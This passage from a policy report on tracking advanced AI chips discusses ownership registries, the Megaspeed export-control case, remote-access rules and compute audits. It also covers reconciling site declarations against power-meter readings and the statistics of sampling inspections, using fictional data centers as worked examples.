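| A new AI developer leases the whole site's computing power | New main user at the next filing | No change | No change |
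| Northfield becomes insolvent | No change, or a missed filing | No change until someone buys the chips | Replies stop if the power goes off |
| Northfield rents chips by the hour over the internet | Nothing about small customers | No change | No change |

The sale of the company is the hardest event to notice. Northfield still owns the chips, so all 30,000 chip entries remain accurate, but none shows who now controls Northfield. Such deals can attract little attention. The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm* reports that SoftBank bought the US corporate entity of SkyVault AI, a data center company led in part by a former Megaspeed executive.

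A chip registry is most useful when chips change owners without moving. It can show which 5,000 chips the fund bought, while the site entry shows only that the chips in the building now have two owners.

In an insolvency, an administrator may take over from the managers while the company still owns the chips, and lenders may also have a claim on the chips. The staff who filed the declarations may have left, and a fine would do little to deter a company that can't pay its debts. Pings could show that the chips were still in place while the creditors argued about them.

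Customers who rent by the hour change too quickly for either registry to track. A chip could have one customer in the morning and another in the afternoon, so an overseer would have to rely on the cloud company's own logs and bills.

### The owners of a $4.6 billion importer

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research organization C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to identify three ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of these chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In the second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third is opaque corporate ownership. The report's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia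 hardware from 2022 to 2025.

C4ADS's conclusion about Megaspeed is much more tentative. It found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but even proof of such ties wouldn't show that any chips had gone there. This is the weakest of the three claims, yet it involves the most money. The purchases and shipments in the other two pathways total about $15 million, a third of one percent of Megaspeed's imports.

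Other reporting helps separate the records from the inferences.

| Question | What the records show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Megaspeed? | Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of it | Whether someone else controls Swiftdata |
| Who owned it before? | It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023 | Whether earlier investors kept any influence |
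| How did it pay for the chips? | Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 | Who provided the money or credit |

The company filings come from AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters story.

The Straits Times describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces a web of companies connecting Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". Past investment is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish who controls Megaspeed today.

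Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. That could be true even if C4ADS's suspicion is right, because a shareholder list names only the legal owners. It may omit a beneficial owner, a person who ultimately owns or controls the company, possibly through several other companies.

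Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew by almost $3 billion in 2024, but its cash flow statement lists only $844,555 going to investing activities. The company probably got most of its equipment on credit or through leases. A lender with the right to seize the chips could also have a great deal of influence without owning any shares, and an ownership form that covered only shareholders would miss that lender.

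Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company was examining whether it had complied with export controls. Counting chips couldn't settle the question of ownership.

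On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a license for every item covered by US export rules, and BIS normally refuses. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

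### Checks on customers

Exporters already collect some information about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald write that they typically ask for a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, they propose a more thorough check:

1. The buyer names its parent companies, beneficial owners, significant shareholders and directors, with the size of each holding. It also states what it will use the chips for and where.
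2. The exporter or an accredited auditor compares those names with government blacklists, usually with software that also searches company records.
3. The exporter certifies to BIS that it has verified the beneficial owners and resolved any warning signs.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. The software can miss a hidden owner if its data is incomplete or out of date. A check that uses only a company's current name could also miss the owner if the name has changed. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that one of the two companies changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A registry should therefore identify companies by registration number.

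The form also has to define ownership carefully. Suppose a parent company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of Northfield:

parent's share of Northfield = 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

The parent has a majority of the votes at each level and can control Northfield, although its share of the profits is only 36 percent. A form that required only the names of owners with a financial interest of at least 50 percent would miss the parent. The form could cover it by also requiring the names of those who can appoint the directors.

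Even a perfect check describes the buyer only on the date it is made. Avellar and Grunewald say that exporters can't use these checks to monitor a customer after the sale, because they make them before shipping and have little reason to repeat them unless the customer orders more. If Northfield bought all its chips in 2024 and its shareholders sold the company in 2026, the exporter's file would still name the old shareholders.

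Megaspeed shows how quickly such a file can go out of date. According to Thairath Online, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Megaspeed's owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company in November 2023, and Nvidia appointed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner four days later. If Nvidia had checked Megaspeed's ownership a week before the appointment, it would have found the previous owner. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office sent a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership".

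Avellar and Grunewald would also have auditors confirm that exporters make these checks, for example whenever a customer buys more than a set number of chips within 12 months. This would expose exporters that prefer not to know their customers. It wouldn't help when a customer that already has all the chips it needs changes owner.

### US rules on foreign subsidiaries

Whether a company may buy American chips can depend on who owns it. Exporters need a license to sell advanced AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

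This requirement dates from November 2023. After BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*). BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

The guidance had little effect on chips already in use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that, until BIS says otherwise, the guidance doesn't require genuine data center operators that follow the other export rules to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. That avoids sudden shutdowns, but it means BIS can't rely on new license applications to learn who controls the existing chips.

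A company's headquarters can also be hard to establish. AFP found Megaspeed's Singapore office locked, with no staff inside, and neighbors hadn't seen anyone come or go for months. The registered address of its Thai company was a two-desk office in a coworking space. These findings show why a registered address isn't enough, though an empty office doesn't prove that the real headquarters is in China. An ownership form should also ask where the directors work and who approves large purchases.

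In September 2025, BIS announced in a *News and Updates* release that any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more companies on the Entity List or its list of military end users would face the same restrictions as its owners. Stakes would be added together, so two listed companies holding 30 and 25 percent would be enough. Exporters would have to investigate a significant minority stake as a warning sign. Policy Risk's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears* reports that BIS then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026. The rule is a good model for a registry because it covers unlisted subsidiaries, but it only works if someone keeps the ownership percentages up to date.

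### US rules on remote users

Remote access lets a company use chips that it does not own and that are in another country. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed was leasing computing power to Alibaba, and Nvidia said at the time that Megaspeed's services were permitted cloud activity. Since November 19, 2026, the BIS rule on remote access has restricted such services above its threshold.

Under this rule, a change in a customer's ownership can matter as much as a delivery of chips. Suppose a startup in Singapore rents 800 H100s from a Malaysian data center that has no customers with Chinese parents, and a Chinese company then buys the startup. If the startup now counts as Chinese, the data center has gone from renting no H100s to Chinese customers to renting them 800, above the threshold of about 760, without any chip moving or any new customer signing up.

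An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case approval of H200 sales to China from January. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that an exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is there. This list comes close to a registry of remote users, but it covers only the users the applicant expects, so it could miss customers who arrive later.

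Avellar and Grunewald describe the Remote Access Security Act, a bill with versions in both chambers of Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access to advanced computing when that access poses risks to national security or foreign policy. The November rule makes the bill less urgent, but a clear law would be harder to challenge than a rule based on older powers.

### Auditing what each customer receives

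To enforce limits on remote access, BIS needs to know how much computing power each customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report this twice a year, using logs that show which chips each customer had, along with bills and usage data. The calculation is:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 5,000 of Northfield's H100s for 30 days and runs them at an average of 40 percent of their peak speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The total is about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the draft superintelligence treaty's limit for a training run. If the cloud company can't measure the share of peak, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power consumption. If it assumed 40 percent and the customer achieved 60 percent, it would understate the total by a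 third.

The threshold in BIS's new rule is based on the computing power supplied at one time, so 800 H100s exceed it whether a customer rents them for a day or a year, although a year's rental allows 365 times as much work. An auditor would therefore have to record the largest number of chips each customer had at once, as well as the total operations.

The auditor also has to check that no customer is missing from the cloud company's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company add up all its customers' work and compare the total with the hours it billed. A company that left a customer out of both records would pass this check, so the auditor should also compare the billed hours with the hours the chips could have run, as in compute accounting, and ask about any large gap.

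Customers can avoid being reported by splitting their use among several cloud companies. Suppose each company must report anyone who uses more than 1 million of its chip-hours in a quarter. A customer that rents 400 H100s for 90 days uses 864,000 chip-hours. If it rents that many from each of three companies, it uses about 2.6 million in total, but none of them has to report it. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

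Sharing only customers' names wouldn't help if each account belonged to a different subsidiary of the same parent, so the cloud companies would need ownership information too. BIS once proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Such a requirement would make the audits much more useful, particularly if it covered ultimate parents.

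Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, since they reveal how much computing power a company's customers buy. They would limit the audits to large customers in high-risk places. The audits can't show what a customer did with the chips, so a customer within its allowance could still use them for something forbidden.

### Where ownership data belongs

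The chip registry should record the legal owner of each chip, because chips in one building can have several owners, and an owner can sell some of them without moving any. The site registry is the better place to record the building's owner, the operator, the tenants and the large remote users, because the operator already knows most of them and can report them once for the whole site.

Parent companies and beneficial owners are harder to place in either registry. If every chip entry listed Northfield's parent, one sale of shares would require 30,000 corrections. Listing the parent in the site entry would require only one, so the site registry is the better choice if a government has to pick one. But the site registry would leave out a company whose chips were all in a warehouse, and a company with 12 sites would have to report the same sale 12 times. A short separate file for each company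 would avoid both problems. Both registries would refer to it by the company's registration number.

An event should trigger an update, because a change of control between two filings could go unrecorded for months, just as the movement of chips could. A workable set of triggers would be:

| Event | Who reports it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains control of a company that owns or operates chips | That company | Company file |
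| An owner sells chips | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | Chip entries |
| A tenant arrives or leaves | Operator | Site entry |
| A company becomes insolvent | Administrator | Company file |
| A remote user passes a size threshold, or a large user gets a new parent | Cloud company | Site entry |

The company should report a sale of its shares whenever control changes, whatever percentage is sold. Where possible, it should report the sale before the deal closes, so that the overseer can object while the old owner is still in charge. A large remote user should have to tell its cloud company about a new parent company, because the cloud company might not find out otherwise.

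Companies should also confirm their ownership once a year, since a subsidiary may not hear that a company several levels above it has been sold. Neither rule would expose a shareholder who secretly acts for someone else. To uncover such an arrangement, investigators would need bank records, loan agreements or an informant.

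## Matching site declarations against chip records

Reconciliation works much like a stocktake. An overseer calculates how many chips a site should have, compares the answer with evidence from people other than the site's operator, and asks the operator to explain any difference. For each model of chip at each site, the calculation is:

expected closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − transfers out − scrapped chips

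DC-0522, a second fictional data center, has only H100s as its AI chips. It had 18,000 on July 1, 2026. Over the next three months 2,500 more arrived, the operator sold 480 to another company, and 20 broke and went to a recycler. On September 30 the site should have had 18,000 + 2,500 − 480 − 20 = 20,000 chips.

Both sites in a transfer have to count their chips on the same date. Even then, if the 480 chips left on September 29 and reached the buyer on October 2, neither site would have them on September 30, and they would seem to be missing. A chip registry can avoid this by listing them as in transit and naming who is responsible for them until they arrive.

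### Comparing lists as well as totals

The chip registry and a site's inventory can show the same total but list different chips. Suppose the registry assigns 20,000 serial numbers to DC-0522 and the operator's inventory also has 20,000, but only 19,400 are on both lists. Then 600 chips registered to the site are missing from the inventory, and the inventory includes 600 others that the registry places elsewhere or doesn't list at all.

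| Where the serial number appears | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | The chip is where it should be | A replica has the real chip's number |
| Chip registry only | Someone scrapped or moved the chip and the paperwork is late | Someone diverted the chip |
| Site inventory only | The chip is older than the registry, or its transfer is not yet on record | Someone smuggled the chip in, or borrowed it to fill a gap |

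An overseer can look up the 600 unexpected numbers first. If the registry lists those chips at another of the operator's sites, and that site has the 600 missing chips, the operator has probably mixed up two deliveries.

The operator could have invented everything in the inventory, so the overseer also needs outside evidence. It can check the arrivals against sales records from Nvidia and the server makers, which should show 20,500 chips delivered in total if none had left DC-0522 before July. Attestation replies show which chips are running, if the chips have software that can send them. The utility's meter shows roughly how many could be running.

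### A nine-megawatt gap

Suppose the site declaration and the chip records both list 20,000 H100s. At the 1.2 kilowatts per H100 in Scher and Thiergart's example, the site should draw 24 megawatts at full load. The meter reads 15 megawatts, enough for 12,500 chips. The 9-megawatt gap corresponds to 7,500 chips, or 37.5 percent of the total.

A monthly average of 15 megawatts would be normal, since it is 62.5 percent of full load and large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity. But if the site never exceeded 15 megawatts in three months, the operator would have to explain why it had bought 7,500 chips that it never seemed to need. To tell these cases apart, the overseer should ask the utility for hourly readings.

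The conversion from megawatts to chips is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a data center's total power draw at roughly twice the rated maximum of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling use power too. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so each one would need about 1.4 kilowatts in total, and 15 megawatts would run only about 10,700 chips. The two conversions differ by 1,800 chips, which might be enough to explain a gap of 1,000 between a site's declaration and the chip records, but not a gap of 7,500.

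| Explanation | Innocent? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are idle or lightly used | Yes | Run every chip at full load and watch the meter |
| The chips are waiting for installation | Yes | Check delivery dates, then switch on a sample |
| Generators or a second power line supply the rest | Yes | Read every meter on the site |
| The operator sold the chips and the registry is out of date | Usually | Find the same serial numbers at the buyer's site |
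| The chips never arrived | Possibly | Compare the seller's, carrier's and warehouse's records |
| The operator moved the chips to an undeclared site | No | Ask the operator to produce chips chosen by serial number |

An overseer can do some of this from an office, starting with delivery dates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. In the example, only 2,500 chips have arrived since July, so installation delays could explain at most a third of the 7,500-chip gap, unless older deliveries had also been waiting.

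The full-load test distinguishes idle chips from absent ones. The operator would run a demanding program on every chip for an hour, and the meter should rise to about 24 megawatts if all the chips are there. This would interrupt customers' work, so the overseer might let the operator choose a quiet night within the next week. The test proves only that the building has equipment that can draw 24 megawatts. To confirm that the registered chips are drawing that power, the overseer would need to visit the site or get signed replies from the chips during the same hour.

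A live video call can narrow down the explanations for a mismatch before anyone travels to the site. Avellar and Grunewald describe walkthroughs in which an auditor tells staff which rack to open and asks them to hold up a code to show that the video isn't a recording. They warn that AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time, and CSET found that video inspections are not secure enough. A call is therefore a reasonable way to resolve a clerical error, but not to clear a company of diverting chips.

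A gap can have several explanations at once. The operator might show that 4,500 chips were idle and 2,500 were in crates, which would leave 500 unexplained. An overseer who closed the case after the first good explanation would miss those 500, which are also the hardest to find by sampling. The operator should have to account for every chip in the gap.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector doesn't need to look at all 20,000. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them at random, then:

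chance that every check misses the problem = (1 − f)ⁿ

With 37.5 percent of the chips missing, each check has a 62.5 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present. Ten checks would all land on present chips only about 0.9 percent of the time (0.625¹⁰ ≈ 0.009). Detecting smaller losses takes many more checks.

| Chips missing out of 20,000 | Chance that 10 checks miss them all | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
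|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (37.5%) | 0.9% | 7 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 35% | 29 |
| 500 (2.5%) | 78% | 119 |
| 200 (1%) | 90% | 299 |
| 20 (0.1%) | 99% | 2,995 |

If each check took ten minutes, 10 checks would take less than two hours and 299 would take about 50 hours. The formula assumes that each check draws from the full list, including chips already checked. An inspector who never checked the same chip twice would do slightly better, but the difference matters only in the last row.

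The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so sampling is very efficient for large fleets. But a small sample can turn up no problems even when many chips are missing. If 5,000 of the 20,000 chips were gone, enough for one of Scher and Thiergart's hidden clusters, ten checks would still fail to detect any missing chips 5.6 percent of the time. Twenty checks would reduce that to 0.3 percent.

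To find missing chips, the inspector has to draw a sample from the chip registry and look for those chips at the site. Picking racks at random would show only chips that are in the building. But reading serial numbers from random machines and checking them against the registry can reveal unregistered chips.

The formula also holds only if the inspector recognizes a missing chip. If a check has a chance d of exposing a substitute, the chance of missing the problem is (1 − f × d)ⁿ. With 37.5 percent missing and d at one half, ten checks miss the problem 12.5 percent of the time instead of 0.9 percent. Against replicas as good as those alleged in the Super Micro case, reading stickers could have a d close to zero, in which case more checks would barely help. Requesting a signed reply from a powered-on chip raises d much more cheaply than extra visits can.

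One missing chip doesn't prove diversion, either. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate, DC-0522 would replace about 23 chips in a quarter. If the operator updated the registry only once a quarter, a sample of 299 taken just before the update would have more than a one in four chance of including a chip that had broken. The inspector would ask for the repair record and draw a larger sample if the operator didn't have one.

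### Random return requests

In work published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which rely on the same arithmetic but don't require sending out inspectors. Holders would ship the chosen chips to a nearby American office within 24 to 48 hours, and staff would check them against export and inventory records and send them back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, so that a holder can't easily ship the chip from an unauthorized place.

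The sample can cover a whole country. If 1 percent of the chips exported to Malaysia were missing, 299 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether Malaysia had 50,000 chips or a million. This would hold even if the losses were spread across dozens of companies, each missing too few chips to stand out.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centers already replace, but the fraction depends on how many chips the country has. A country with a million chips would replace about 4,500 a year, and 299 requests would add 7 percent to that. A country with 100,000 chips would replace about 450, and the same requests would add two-thirds. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending holders a chip from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

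Some newer chips are difficult to send individually. Nvidia's GB200 combines two AI chips and a general-purpose processor on one board, so a company asked for one chip would have to remove all three. The receiving offices would also need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a transplanted serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the cost by starting with a few places where diversion is most likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

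Return requests are most useful for choosing where to inspect. Someone running diverted chips abroad has to find each requested chip, shut it down and bring it back in time, or send a fake. BIS has good reason to visit a company that is late twice in a year, even if both chips eventually arrive.

The requests can cover only chips in the registry. Avellar and Grunewald want the registry to include re-exports from third countries as well as direct US exports, but they doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate. If a holder in Singapore resold a chip to a buyer in Thailand without reporting it, the registry would still list the Singapore holder, who would at least have to explain who had the chip now.

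### The world's chips

The same comparison can be tried worldwide, by matching chip makers' sales to known owners. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents had a known owner, leaving 4.5 million without one. Further tracing might reduce that remainder to about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

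Their paper calls these units chips, but the difference matters to anyone counting physical chips. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in one quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. An inspector who read the 2 million as a number of chips would expect to find about 1.2 million more than were shipped.

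The remainder is also a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors change it a great deal.

| Change | Effect on the 4.5 million |
|---|---|
| Remove a double count of Oracle's chips, if the figures predate the correction | Down by about 1 million |
| Raise or lower the named owners' share of the total by 5 percentage points | Down or up by about 1 million |
| Bring the total forward to September 2026, with the same share untraced | Up by about 4 million |

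Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until April 15, Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. The error was about as large as the whole quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. Their paper doesn't make clear whether its figures come from before or after the correction.

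Errors of 5 points are quite possible, because nobody traced these chips one by one. Epoch AI started from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. It used analysts' estimates to divide that half among the companies, then adjusted the results to fit their capital spending. Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, for example, went from about 11 to 13 percent. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI's range spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, from 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

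Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, so the last quarter added about 4 million. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the first three quarters of 2026 would have added about 5.0, 6.3 and 8.0 million, for a projected total of 39 million by the end of September. If 22 percent were still untraced, that would be nearly 9 million H100-equivalents. Any limit based on the 2025 figures is therefore out of date.

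Combining figures with different scopes can create an apparent gap where none exists. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed total. Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million, but the projection above gives only 31 million for the middle of the year. Much of the difference may come from sites still under construction, which Liang's count includes. An overseer could therefore mistake chips that have not yet been delivered for missing ones.

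Chips that are not running yet cause the opposite error. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and 12 million if they take two. Ordinary delays could therefore have left 20 to 40 percent of everything sold drawing no power, about the same proportion as at DC-0522.

### What the remainder can limit

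If the total and the named owners' holdings were both accurate, subtracting the holdings from the total would give the maximum number of counted chips that unidentified buyers could own. That is useful against a company or criminal group that buys through unknown intermediaries. Even then, the limit would be loose, because a remainder of 1 million H100-equivalents would be enough for 200 hidden clusters of 5,000 H100s each.

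Ownership data alone can't set a limit on hidden clusters in general, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. A company named as an owner could have an undeclared building, or its government could take chips from it. Epoch AI assigned the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in its China category to Chinese customers as a group, without addresses. Outsiders have found some of the sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Based on the latest figure for Colossus 2, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or less than a tenth of the China category.

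The total leaves out some chips. Epoch AI covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which account for the large majority of the world's AI chip capacity. It doesn't track every smaller maker, and its data for designers other than Nvidia and Google begin only in 2024. Its count of chips by owner also excludes stock that chip makers have not yet sold. Chips from a secret production line would be missing from both the chip records and the site declarations, so comparing the two would not reveal them.

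A large remainder does not show that anyone is hiding chips, because Epoch AI's "Other" category includes legitimate companies such as Tesla. The category probably also included most smuggled chips at first, since the smugglers' front companies bought them outside China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of the 3.36 million in the category. On April 30, Epoch AI added smuggling estimates to its ownership data, which now gives a likely country for part of the remainder but no address.

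Comparing estimates made in different ways is more informative than the remainder. China held 5.5 percent of the world's AI computing power through legal sales at the end of 2025, and the estimated smuggling would raise that to about 9 percent. Epoch AI's newer figure, which uses customs records and China's own chip production, is about 10 percent. The two figures may agree partly by chance, because they cover different periods and one measures computing power by owner while the other measures it by location. But their agreement is some evidence that the smuggling estimate is roughly right.

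### What overseers would need

The records have to use the same identifiers. Sellers and customs officers often record servers, while a chip registry lists chips. If a server with eight H200s has one serial number on the invoice and eight in the registry, someone has to keep a list that connects them and update it when a technician replaces a chip. Each entry also needs the site number and the company's registration number. The registries should record how many physical chips of each model there are and calculate H100-equivalents afterward, because 1 million H100-equivalents could be 1 million H100s or about 435,000 TPUv7s.

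The sources have to be actually independent, and sources that look separate may not be. Epoch AI, for example, estimated how many chips xAI owned from the capacity of xAI's data centers. That is a sensible way to fill a gap, but the estimate can't be used to check the capacity figures it was derived from.

Overseers also need to know what is at the site now, whereas BIS's records only add up what a buyer has received. For DC-0522 they would still show 20,500 chips after the operator sold 480 and scrapped 20, and even if it later sold 10,000 more. BIS already requires inventory logs from validated data centers, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to other buyers.

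Getting access to the records is harder, because the most useful ones are confidential. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can see export filings, but the government doesn't publish them, for commercial and national security reasons. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors and give them secure access to the relevant filings. No such accreditation system exists yet. BIS would struggle to do all the work itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close its resource gap. They think language models could automate much of the document review, leaving people to investigate the mismatches.

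An auditor can check a data center's chip inventory without seeing all of it. The operator of DC-0522 could give BIS a cryptographic fingerprint of the full inventory, like the one proposed for TSMC's archive, before BIS chose which chips to check. The operator would then reveal only the entries for those chips, along with proof that they belonged to the original list. It couldn't change the inventory after learning which chips would be checked, and a leak from the auditor would expose the records of a few hundred chips instead of 20,000. This may be the only arrangement rival governments would accept.

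Even perfect access would cover only the sites and chips on record. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on particular facilities. That approach contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the agency afterward began to use a much broader range of information about each country. An overseer of AI chips would have the same reason to have some investigators skip the reconciliation work and look for buildings that appear in neither registry.
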